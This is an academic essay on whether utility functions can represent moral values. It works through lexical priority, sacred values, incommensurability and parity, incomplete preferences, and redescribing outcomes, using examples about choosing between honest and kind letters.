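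John McDowell proposed in the 1970s that virtue *silences* competing considerations instead of outweighing them. On his view, danger normally gives a person a reason to run away, but gives her none when courage requires her to stay. This resembles Taylor's remark, in the essay that Watson reprinted, that one can often save one's life without any question of honour arising. But Taylor's strong evaluator may be very tempted by the cowardly act, so if courage silences her fear, she still feels it but it no longer counts as a reason to run.

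A higher value may also change what counts as a benefit. If Gentle leaves the writer's friend believing that his manuscript is nearly finished, she may think that his pleasure in reading it isn't a kindness to him. Suppose she counts kindness only in letters that score at least 2 for honesty, then adds the scores that count. Warm gets 5, Balanced 4 and Gentle 1. She would never send Gentle in place of Balanced, however pleasant she made it. Yet she would use the email program if the chance q of its attaching Gentle were below 1 in 4, because its expected score, 5 − 4q, would then be above 4. Her preferences therefore satisfy continuity, even though no amount of kindness can make up for serious dishonesty.

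Silencing may not always be this harmless, depending on how it treats risk. If she thinks using an unreliable program is itself a betrayal of her friend, Warm's extra kindness may not count either. She would then have to decide how unreliable a program must be before using it becomes a betrayal. If she decides that any chance of error is enough, she is back to lexical priority.

### Offers that offend

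Psychologists have studied people who say they would never trade one value for another. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. This sounds like lexical priority, but the researchers add that the definition describes what communities declare, and that people's actual choices may not match.

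In their first experiment, political activists from across the spectrum judged routine exchanges, such as paying for a house or a gardener, and taboo ones, such as buying human organs. In the second, participants read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. In another version, he had to choose between two children. People responded to the taboo trade-offs with outrage and with what Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing, meaning acts that reaffirm the threatened value. They were also angrier at the director if he thought for a long time about the money, even if he then saved the boy, but they judged him more favourably for thinking longer when he was choosing between two children.

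Lexical priority doesn't explain that difference, because the slow director and the quick one both put the boy's life first. Participants objected to what the slow one had been considering. Tetlock and colleagues explain this by *constitutive incommensurability*, which exists when comparing two values undermines one of them. For example, someone who works out what a friendship is worth in money has failed as a friend. That is close to an attention-based value, since part of being a friend is not attending to the price. But the experiments involved no small probabilities, so they don't bear on continuity. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) also reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. If life had lexical priority over money, redescribing the exchange shouldn't make it acceptable.

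In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that required compromise over issues such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some deals added a material benefit, and others added a symbolic concession in which the other side gave up something it held sacred. Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition, while the symbolic concession reduced them.

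Lexical priority would not predict this result. If land came first and money second, adding money to a deal could break a tie in its favour or make no difference, but it could never make the deal worse. More likely, the money changed what accepting the deal meant, from a painful compromise to a sale. Several of the same researchers later found a similar effect among a minority of Iranians who treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred (Dehghani et al., 2010). All of these deals were hypothetical, and people in a dispute have a reason to sound immovable. Neither study asked anyone to accept a small risk to a sacred value, so both are evidence about how people respond to offers, not about continuity.

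In *The Price of Your Soul* (2012), Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 American adults who were reading statements that ranged from "You are a tea drinker" to positions on abortion and gay marriage. Participants chose between opposing statements, and afterwards could either bid for up to $100 in real money to sign a document disavowing a choice or refuse to sell. When participants read statements they later refused to sell, there was more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier research had linked to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people process sacred values as rules and not by weighing costs and benefits.

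Activity in these two brain regions is weak evidence for a particular kind of reasoning, because both are active in many other tasks. Even if the inference is right, it concerns how people reach their choices, and a utility function could still fit the choices of someone who follows rules. Someone who refuses $100 also might accept a larger sum.

### Protected values and small probabilities

Baron and Leshner come closest to testing continuity. They study *protected values*, which people say they wouldn't sacrifice for any benefit, however small the sacrifice. In their first experiment, they interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or dumping a factory's rubbish in a river. On average, the students said 57% of the actions were unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to try to think of benefits that would make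 these actions acceptable.

| Action | Called it unacceptable whatever the benefit | Of these, could think of a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting down an old-growth forest | 58% | 69% |
| Buying clothes made by young children | 36% | 71% |
| Exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals | 80% | 46% |
| Dumping rubbish in a river | 90% | 40% |

The students found counterexamples for about half of their protected values but changed their answers for only 10% of them. This could mean that most of the values survived the challenge, or that the students didn't notice that a counterexample contradicts "no matter how great the benefits". In a second experiment, 50 people recruited online could choose among several reasons for and against similar actions. They said in 38% of cases that they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable, and in 30% that it was acceptable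 if it saved a human life. A willingness to make exceptions to save lives refutes the claim that no benefit of any kind would be enough, but it doesn't refute lexical priority, because life could rank above the protected value.

Baron and Leshner's experiments on probability are more relevant. People were less likely to call a value protected when a violation was less probable or smaller. Someone who gives a value lexical priority shouldn't change her answer in either case, since any reduction in the higher value, however unlikely or slight, outweighs every gain in the lower one. So at least some of the people who call a value absolute don't give it lexical priority. But the effect was only partial, and anyone who went on protecting a value at the lower probabilities may still violate continuity.

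The evidence is less settled on how people with protected values respond to quantity. Earlier studies found that they tend to regard destroying a large forest as no worse than destroying a small one. Later experiments reproduced this result with one question format, but with another, people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity than other people were. Their answers may therefore depend as much on the question format as on their values.

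Baron and Leshner suggest that people who call a value absolute are thinking of violations of a certain size and probability. This leaves open whether they give the value a large finite weight or ignore risks below some threshold. Changing the benefit can show which they are doing. If the writer gives honesty a weight of 1,000, doubling the extra kindness she could gain will roughly double the risk to honesty she accepts in choosing Gentle. If she ignores every chance below 1 in 1,000 and otherwise puts honesty first, doubling the kindness won't change the risk she accepts.

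A threshold would let her satisfy continuity for these three letters, since she would ignore a small enough chance of Gentle and prefer the mixture of Warm and Gentle to Balanced. But she would then violate independence. Suppose two programs normally attach Warm, but one has a 1 in 2,000 chance of attaching Gentle instead, and the other has the same chance of attaching Balanced instead. She would ignore both possible errors and regard the programs as equally good, even though she prefers Balanced to Gentle.

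## What if two values cannot be ranked?

A writer who always puts honesty first can still compare any two letters. But suppose she rereads Blunt and Gentle, thinks about what her friend needs, and can't find that either is better. A utility function could represent the letters as equally good by giving them the same number, but Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang both use the *small-improvement argument* to show that options like these are often not equally good.

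The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Raz's example of a choice between a legal career and a musical one. Someone may have good prospects in both and judge neither better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make the legal career better. For many people it wouldn't, which suggests that the careers weren't equally good to begin with.

### A slightly kinder Blunt

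Suppose the writer can't say exactly how much honesty matters relative to kindness. She thinks any weight w from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable for honesty, with 1 − w for kindness. She then writes a new letter, Candid, which is Blunt with an added line of thanks that raises its kindness from 1 to 1.1. The weighted totals are as follows.

| Letter | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
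| Candid | 1.86 | 2.05 | 2.24 |
| Balanced | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gentle | 2.20 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

Blunt and Gentle both score between 1.8 and 2.2 depending on the weight, and neither scores higher at every weight. Candid is just as honest as Blunt and slightly kinder, so it scores higher than Blunt at every weight, but it still scores lower than Gentle at a weight of 0.4. Blunt and Gentle are therefore not exactly equal, because if they were, anything better than Blunt would also be better than Gentle.

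A larger improvement would be enough, because a letter that scores 3 for honesty beats Gentle at every weight in the range once its kindness score is above about 1.67. If the letters were tied, any improvement would break the tie.

### Why neither letter seems better

The argument assumes that neither letter is better, but the writer knows only that neither seems better to her. Perhaps one is better and she doesn't know which. This must sometimes be right, since she may not know how her friend takes criticism. Chang (2002) replies in *The possibility of parity* that people can hardly be ignorant in every such case. For example, someone may find that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't taste better than the coffee.

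There is another reason to doubt that ignorance explains every case. Suppose the writer believes that there is a correct weight, equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Its average is 0.5, where Blunt and Gentle tie and Candid scores 2.05. If she maximises the expected score, the line of thanks should be enough to make her send Candid. If she thought lower weights more likely, she might prefer Gentle, but she would still have a ranking that a utility function would represent. So if she remains torn after the improvement, she isn't averaging over an unknown weight.

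In "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997), John Broome explains such cases by treating "better" as vague, like "bald". Each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is then one acceptable way of making the word precise. Whichever weight she uses, one letter is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which of these is true. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. There is surely no exact kindness score at which a blunt letter becomes better than Gentle, so the boundary is vague. If incomparable letters lay on one side of it, then near the boundary it would be false that Gentle is better but not quite false that the blunt letter is. Broome thinks the blunt letter would then simply be better, so the boundary could not be vague after all. Critics have offered counterexamples to the principle behind this last step.

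Chang objects that deciding a vague case leaves nothing further to settle, whereas deciding a hard choice leaves what she calls a "resolutional remainder". People can stipulate that a borderline bald man counts as bald, but if the writer stipulated that Blunt counts as better, she could still wonder whether it was. This is a good objection if all vagueness is like that of "bald". However, "person" may be vague too, and few people would feel that a stipulation had settled whether a borderline case was a person.

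Raz accepts that neither letter is better and that they aren't equally good, and concludes they are incomparable. Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, that two options can be *on a par*, which means they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, so it has to rule out incomparability as well as ignorance and vagueness.

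Chang uses the chaining argument for that step. Mozart is clearly a better artist than a very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. We can imagine a series of sculptors from the bad one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. She holds that a slight improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". On this view, it resembles the old argument that a single grain is a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. *Parity and Comparability* also questions this part of Chang's case.

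The letters show how the premise could fail. If Curt scores 1 for both honesty and kindness, we can raise its honesty a tenth of a point at a time until it matches Blunt. Gentle is better than the altered letter at every weight while that letter's honesty is 2.3 or less, but not once it reaches 2.4. If two letters were comparable only when their ranking was the same at every weight, that tenth of a point would make these two incomparable. Chang can reply that the letters are on a par from 2.4 onward, and Raz that they are incomparable, and the weights can't settle the disagreement because they fit both descriptions.

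If either Raz or Chang is right, the letters have no complete ranking for a single utility function to represent, so it matters less here which of them is right. On Broome's view, many functions are equally acceptable. If the writer simply doesn't know how the letters rank, one of those functions is correct.

### The theorem without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealization, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann (1962) developed a theory that doesn't need it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought all the axioms of utility theory described people inaccurately, but he also found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

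The original proof used completeness to find a mixture of a better and a worse letter exactly as good as Blunt. Suppose the better letter is Warm, which scores 2 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and the worse one is Curt. A mixture that gives Warm with probability p and Curt otherwise scores 1 + p(2 − w), while Blunt scores 1 + 2w. The mixture scores higher than Blunt for every w in its range if p is above about 0.86, and lower for every w if p is below 0.5. For any p in between, the writer doesn't rank the two, so she has a range of probabilities instead of the single one the theorem requires.

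Aumann kept a single utility function but required only that if the writer prefers one lottery to another, the preferred one has higher expected utility. A lottery can have higher expected utility without her preferring it. The weighted total with w at 0.5 meets this requirement because it gives a higher number to every letter or lottery she prefers, but it also puts Candid above Gentle, though she doesn't rank those two. Someone who knew only this function couldn't tell which of its rankings were her preferences.

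In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences exactly. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes their result as a rule of unanimity. If U is the set, then

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U.

The writer prefers one lottery to another if every function scores it at least as high and some function scores it higher. If some functions score the first lottery higher and others score the second higher, she has no preference. McCarthy and colleagues show that, for a finite set of outcomes, such a set of functions exists if she counts each lottery as at least as good as itself and her preferences are transitive and meet independence and a modified continuity condition. Under the modified condition, if every mixture of lotteries x and y that gives x some chance, however small, is better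 than z, then y must be at least as good as z.

The set is like a committee that must be unanimous. According to *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022), the decision maker in some economic examples really is several agents, each with a utility function. The writer's committee has one member for every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. A committee with only the members at 0.4 and 0.6 would have the same preferences, because a lottery that scores at least as high as another at both of those weights also does so at every weight in between.

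Unanimity has the awkward consequence that the writer can be required to prefer a coin toss between two drafts to a third draft, even though she prefers neither of the two to the third. Suppose she has another draft, Stiff, which is as honest as Balanced but scores only 1.9 for kindness. Its total is between 1.94 and 1.96, depending on the weight. A fair coin toss between Blunt and Gentle scores exactly 2 at every weight, so she must prefer the toss to sending Stiff. Yet she prefers neither Blunt nor Gentle to Stiff, because each scores only 1.8 at one end of the range of weights.

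Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, uses a similar example. A consumer doesn't prefer trading two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, to keeping what he has. But an even chance of the two trades gives him an expected gain of one apple and one orange. Lederman proposes that if someone prefers one lottery to another, she should prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. He calls this condition Negative Dominance. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies it, but he proves that, given some other plausible assumptions, it conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. He develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence.

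A defender of independence could argue that the coin toss has a higher expected score whichever weight the writer settles on. This is persuasive if she expects to settle on one. If Raz or Chang is right and there may be no weight to settle on, it is less clear why she should prefer the toss. Giving up completeness may then mean giving up independence too, in which case a set of utility functions with a unanimity rule would no longer represent her preferences.

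### Levi's permitted options

Klingefjord and colleagues credit two philosophers with "sound mathematical foundations" for calculating preferences from values, and Levi comes closer than the other to providing them. His *Hard Choices* (1986) concerns people who must act before resolving a conflict between values. They have a set of permissible valuations, and Levi's rule allows them to choose any option that is best on at least one of them. Under uncertainty, the best option on a valuation is the one with the highest expected value. If someone is torn between two valuations, Levi also counts every weighted compromise between them as permissible, because each is a possible way of resolving the conflict.

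If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, the writer may send any of her three original letters, since each is best or tied for best at some weight in that range. If she considered only the weights 0.4 and 0.6, without Levi's compromises, Balanced would come second at both and she couldn't send it. But the unanimity rule gives the same preferences in both cases. The choices Levi's rule permits therefore depend on which valuations she considers permissible, and we can't fully infer those valuations from her preferences.

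Nor does the rule rank the options in pairs, as Stiff shows.

| Menu | Options the rule permits |
|---|---|
| Blunt, Stiff | Both |
| Stiff, Gentle | Both |
| Blunt, Stiff, Gentle | Blunt and Gentle |

Stiff scores higher than Blunt at a weight of 0.4 and higher than Gentle at a weight of 0.6, so she may send Stiff when either is the only alternative. When both are available, Stiff is never best, because at every weight either Blunt or Gentle scores at least 2. No ranking that compares options two at a time can produce this pattern, because neither Blunt nor Gentle rules out Stiff by itself.

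Levi's rule thus gives a set of permitted options for each menu. If only one option is permitted, the choice is settled. If several are, Levi allows further criteria, such as how bad each option's worst result would be, to narrow them down. Without such criteria, the writer might swap Candid for Gentle and then Gentle for Blunt. The rule permits each swap, but she ends up with Blunt, which is worse than Candid. This is why some critics think people with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

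Levi's rule takes the permissible valuations as given, which is the larger problem for Klingefjord and colleagues' claim. By attending to honesty and kindness, the writer learns what to look for in a letter, but not that honesty deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. If she knew only that both criteria matter, every weight from 0 to 1 would be permissible. The unanimity rule would then rank one letter above another only if it did at least as well on both criteria and better on one. She would still prefer Candid to Blunt, but she couldn't rank any of Blunt, Balanced and Gentle against each other.

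### Chang's more comprehensive value

Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, asks what makes one option better overall when another is better in some respects. In her example, one philosopher is more original and insightful, while another writes more clearly and has a better sense of history. If the first is the better philosopher, Chang thinks this is because philosophical talent includes all these qualities and determines how much each counts. She proposes that a more comprehensive value does the same for qualities that seem to have little in common, and that this value often has no name. For the writer, it might be something like being a good friend to someone who has asked for an honest reading.

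She argues that the separate values can't determine their own importance, because something must first establish which of them are relevant. Physical beauty is relevant when a clothing designer chooses between two models, even if they are twins and it makes no difference, but it is irrelevant when a department appoints a philosopher. A theory on which every value counts in every choice can't distinguish these cases, because in both beauty would count but make no difference.

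Chang therefore distinguishes a teacher's failing to see that his student's needs matter in a discussion from his seeing this but wrongly concluding that his own enjoyment matters more. Only the first mistake is a failure to attend to a value. The definition of an attention-based value covers what the teacher should look for, but to avoid the second mistake he must also judge how much the student's needs matter relative to his own enjoyment.

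On Chang's account, the writer cannot supply this judgement by stipulating that w is 0.5, because the stipulation, rather than a more comprehensive value, would then determine how honesty and kindness compare. She illustrates the difference with a beauty pageant. If the judging is based on a dated ideal of femininity, someone who gives poise in a swimsuit 90% of the marks has misunderstood that ideal. If there is no ideal behind the formula, he has only proposed a different formula. A more comprehensive value would similarly make some weights for honesty and kindness mistaken, so it must be more than a list of weights.

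Chang doesn't provide a method for the writer to find out which weights are mistaken. She says that the parts of a value have a unity, but she declines to say what the unity consists in. She compares it to a jigsaw puzzle whose picture determines where the pieces go. This may explain what makes a comparison true, but it doesn't tell someone without the picture how to work out the answer. The paper contains no mathematics, and Chang rejects the idea that whether one thing is better than another depends on how strongly people prefer each. In her view, someone with conflicting preferences still has to ask what she should prefer overall.

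In *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*, the philosopher James Okapal interprets Chang as claiming that a single comprehensive value indicates the rational choice in each situation, and he finds her arguments for this inadequate. Even if such a value always exists, it may not rank the options. Chang allows options to be on a par, so Blunt and Gentle might be on a par with respect to being a good friend. The writer would then know which value governs her choice and still have no preference between the letters.

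Some values may also have no more comprehensive value above them. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, adopt Chang's idea that a comparison needs a value to cover it, but deny that any single value covers every choice. They imagine a university choosing between two researchers. One has an h-index (a measure of how often others cite her work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, while the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. They think no higher value, such as academic quality, puts research and teaching on a common scale, so selectors who consider only these two candidates must decide by either research or teaching.

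This seems too strong. For a job that involves both research and teaching, a candidate with an h-index of 61 and a teaching rating of 9 is surely better than one with 62 and 2. But the selectors can make that judgement without an exact exchange rate, since a wide range of weights would support it. Walasek and Brown's case is also indirect, because they argue mainly that some puzzling choices are easier to explain without a common scale.

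Klingefjord and colleagues credit Chang with the idea that one value can balance others, for example by showing when to put honesty before tact, but they don't calculate preferences in her way either. Participants in their process judge whether a proposed value balances the others, and about 4% of conflicts remain unresolved. By their definition, someone who has learned to choose by the wiser value no longer needs the other one in that context. The writer might find such a value, perhaps telling her friend, in a way he can use, the one thing that would most improve the manuscript. It could give her a clear preference among the letters, but she would have reached it by thinking further about friendship, not by calculating it from honesty and kindness.

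## Can redescribing the outcomes always restore a utility function?

Many of the problems so far arise because descriptions of outcomes, such as "he receives Gentle" or "she takes an apple", leave out too much. A defender of utility functions can reply that an outcome should include whatever the person attends to, a move philosophers call redescription. Sen's dinner guest is then consistent, because "took the last apple" and "took an apple and left another" are different outcomes. She ranks the first below taking no apple and the second above it.

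Redescribing the outcomes is the strongest general reply to apparent violations of transitivity and independence. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, report that the philosopher Richard Bradley largely endorses this reply in a recent book, though they criticize it themselves. Redescription doesn't help with letters the writer can't rank, however, since a longer description of Blunt and Gentle won't by itself make her prefer one of them.

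### One treat and two children

A mother has one treat and two children, Ann and Ben. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either, because she wants them to have an equal chance. The example goes back to Peter Diamond (1967) and Mark Machina (1989). Write A for "Ann gets the treat" and B for "Ben gets the treat". Her preferences are

A ~ B, but ½A + ½B ≻ B.

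Independence rules out preferring the coin toss to both A and B. Since A and B are equally good, mixing each of them half and half with B must give two equally good lotteries. The first is the coin toss and the second is just B, so the toss can't be better than B. No assignment of utilities can rank the toss above both outcomes either, because an average is never higher than the highest value in it. If A and B both have a utility of 5, for example, the toss also averages 5.

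She cares about each child's chance of getting the treat, not only about who ends up with it. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* proves that even very weak versions of this concern conflict with independence. It also points out that several economic models of people who care about fairness fail to capture this concern when they are extended to lotteries using expected utility.

The mother can fit the theory if the outcomes include how the child came to get the treat.

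| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Ann gets it by a fair draw | 1 |
| Ben gets it by a fair draw | 1 |
| Ann gets it because her mother picked her | 0 |
| Ben gets it because his mother picked him | 0 |

Tossing the coin now scores 1 and picking a child scores 0. Independence still requires an equal mixture of the last two outcomes to be exactly as good as either, but the coin toss is no longer that mixture, so the mother doesn't violate independence by preferring the toss.

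The writer has the opposite attitude to chance. She prefers Balanced to Gentle, but she would rather choose Gentle herself than let a die decide between the two. This also violates independence, which requires her to prefer the die because it might give her Balanced and otherwise gives her Gentle anyway. Redescribing the outcomes again removes the violation, because she can then rank "Gentle, chosen with him in mind" above "Balanced, chosen by a die".

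### Regret and disappointment

The most famous violation of independence involves only money. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices, which we can set up using an urn of 100 numbered balls, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 100 |
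| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Many people take the safer lottery in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But within each choice, the two lotteries pay the same on balls 12–100, and the two choices are identical on balls 1–11. In terms of utilities, the first preference requires 0.11u(100) to be greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

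Suppose u(500) = 1, u(100) = 0.8 and u(0) = 0. The riskier lottery then has the higher expected utility in both choices, by 0.812 to 0.8 and by 0.1 to 0.088. But we can redescribe the outcome of drawing ball 11 in the first choice as getting nothing and regretting having turned down a certain 100 million. If "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −2, the riskier lottery's expected utility in the first choice falls to 0.792, below 0.8, and the usual choices maximise expected utility. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that, with this flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero".

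Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that this redescription adds regret only where it is needed. Someone who takes the safer lottery and draws one of the first ten balls also has something to regret. If she works out her regrets ball by ball, they are the same in both choices, at most 0.2 for the safer lottery and at most 0.8 for the riskier one. A person who wants to minimize her greatest possible regret will therefore choose the safer lottery both times, which isn't what people do.

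Disappointment does better, because it depends on how a prize compares with the others the same lottery might have paid. Suppose a person loses 0.02 of utility whenever her prize is below the lottery's average. She then prefers the safer lottery in the first choice, by 0.8 to 0.794, and the riskier one in the second, by 0.082 to about 0.070. But her preference now changes with the prize on balls 12–100, which Savage's sure-thing principle forbids. One can restore the principle by making disappointment part of the outcome. In the first choice, the safer lottery then pays "100" on those balls and the riskier one pays "100, with disappointment", so they no longer have an outcome in common and the principle doesn't apply. Baccelli and Mongin think this achieves little, because they want the principle to imply the usual choices, not just to be consistent with them.

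That may be too strict a requirement for a theory of someone's values. People expect independence only to allow a mother to toss coins, not to imply that she should. Their other objection is harder to answer, because a redescription explains nothing if someone applies it only where an axiom would otherwise fail.

One can also keep the outcomes and change the rule for averaging their utilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak does this in a theory where "nothing" has the same utility in every lottery, but a person can give more weight to the worst possibilities. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, notes that Richard Pettigrew has shown how to rewrite her theory as ordinary expected utility with a suitably restricted utility function. So whether to change the outcomes or the rule may be partly a matter of convenience.

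### When any behaviour fits

If outcomes can be described in unlimited detail, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, the writer's choice to send Balanced on Monday and Gentle on Tuesday maximises a function that assigns 1 to the complete history in which she did so and 0 to every other history. If she had burned all the letters, a different function would have fitted her behaviour equally well.

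Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. He was replying to people who took coherence arguments to show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Coherence arguments hold that agents who violate conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's do worse by their own standards. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates Shah's reply with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a function that returns 1 if it does what it actually does in each situation. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the reply is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals.

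Tversky gave a similar warning about the Allais choices in 1975. He wrote that without limits on how one interprets the outcomes, expected utility theory becomes empty both as a description of people and as advice to them. The axioms can't give anyone a reason to change her mind if nobody can violate them.

Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function and doesn't think this is a problem. In his view, philosophers use expected utility as a general account of how to act on one's goals and information, whatever the goals are. For any behaviour, one can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave that way, and the behaviour is surely a good means to that goal. Economists, by contrast, want laws of supply and demand, so they assume that utility depends only on material goods. Schwarz sees no reason to treat the economists' description of the outcomes as the correct one and every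 other as a redescription.

He is right that if the writer cares how she chose it, we have no special reason to treat "he receives Gentle" as the real outcome. But on his defence, saying that a utility function can represent her values is a very weak claim, because one can also represent the twitching creature's. The claim is informative only if we specify which differences between outcomes may count.

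### Which differences may count?

John Broome's best-known example is a man called Maurice. Given a choice between visiting Rome and staying at home, he stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. This looks like a cycle. If staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, his ranking has no loop:

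home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

Someone could make the same three choices because he is muddled, without any thought of cowardice, and the same redescription would make him consistent too. To prevent this, Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home if cowardice is worth avoiding, and the mother may distinguish a fair draw from her own pick if fairness matters. But the writer may not distinguish a Gentle she sends on a Tuesday from one she sends on a Wednesday if the day makes no difference to her friend or to anything else worth caring about.

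Expected utility theory can't apply this test. It takes a person's preferences as given, and none of its axioms implies that cowardice matters and weekdays don't, so someone has to judge separately what is worth caring about. Taylor could welcome the proposal, since this is the kind of judgement he calls strong evaluation. But a utility function can't replace such judgements if it depends on them to fix its outcomes.

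In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used this problem against followers of Hume. He describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational by itself. A moderate Humean adds that some patterns of preferences, such as cycles, are irrational. But if any difference is enough to make two outcomes distinct, no pattern of choices is a cycle, so this added claim doesn't constrain what anyone does. For it to constrain anyone, the moderate Humean would have to admit that some preferences are irrational by themselves, such as a preference between two identical letters sent on different days.

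Baccelli and Mongin say the word "rational" in Broome's test is ambiguous. It may mean only that a choice fits the person's other attitudes, in which case we need only suppose that she cares about politeness or courage. Or it may mean that those attitudes are justified, in which case we would have to ask whether politeness was appropriate on that occasion, and perhaps what justifies politeness as a social institution.

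Schwarz objects to the test for a different reason. Suppose the writer does prefer Tuesdays and will pay to have her letter go out on one. If rationality requires her to be indifferent between the days, Broome's test gives the two outcomes the same utility, so paying counts as failing to maximise utility. Schwarz thinks it more accurate to say that she acts sensibly given her desire, even though the desire itself isn't sensible.

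In 1996 James Dreier defended redescription with a test based on what the person actually cares about. He pointed out that Broome's test can excuse people whose preferences are inconsistent. It may be rational to care about cowardice, but if the muddled man doesn't, his preferences are still cyclic. Dreier would therefore ask people whether they were treating the options as different when they chose. If they weren't, their preferences are inconsistent. He conceded that nobody could learn this from choices alone, but argued that this is true however the options are described. The option a person turns down today always differs from the one she accepts tomorrow, if only in its date, so anyone who says her preferences are cyclic has already assumed that the difference doesn't matter to her.

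Dreier's test is a good defence against the charge of emptiness, because a person can fail it. It also suits attention-based values, which Edelman and his collaborators already identify through interviews. Its main weakness is that people may not be able to answer the question. Baccelli and Mongin think it works for simple cases such as Sen's. But someone who made the usual Allais choices may not recognise "nothing, with regret" as her own description of what she stood to get. She may say she would have regretted the gamble, but regret could have influenced her without her distinguishing two outcomes.

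### Lotteries that could not happen

Redescription has another, less discussed problem. In Maurice's new ranking, staying at home instead of visiting Rome is better than staying at home instead of mountaineering. He can never choose between these two, because each requires him to have been offered a different alternative to staying at home. Broome calls preferences of this kind nonpractical, and Dreier calls them impractical. They can't show in behaviour, but transitivity over the redescribed outcomes must hold for them as well as for the preferences Maurice can act on.

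Maurice may still have such a preference. People compare many things they could never choose between, such as living in ancient Athens and living in ancient Rome, and Maurice could say which evening at home would leave him more ashamed. Dreier relies on answers like this. Broome worries that if Maurice reaches his answer by judging which evening would be worse, the preference depends on a judgement about value, which a Humean wanted to avoid.

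The mother's case is more serious, because the theorem requires her to have preferences about contradictory acts. In Savage's theory, an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. With two states, heads and tails, and two outcomes, "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it", there are four acts. The mother can perform all of them, by giving the treat to Ann, giving it to Ben, or tossing the coin with Ann on heads or on tails. After the redescription there are four outcomes and therefore 4² = 16 acts, but she can still perform only the original four. The other twelve include one in which Ann wins a fair draw however the coin lands, and one in which the coin determines who gets the treat although nobody gets it by a draw.

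Broome named Savage's requirement the *Rectangular Field Assumption*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's conditions are plausible only if the outcomes include everything that matters to the person, but the more the outcomes include, the more of the required acts are nonsense.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has the same difficulty, because it requires preferences over every lottery between outcomes. Suppose one outcome is "sent Blunt out of honesty". To measure its utility, the writer has to compare it with a lottery between a better outcome and a worse one, say "sent Balanced out of care for him" and "sent Gentle out of fear". But if a die determines which letter goes out, she sends it because of how the die fell, not out of care or fear, so that lottery couldn't occur.

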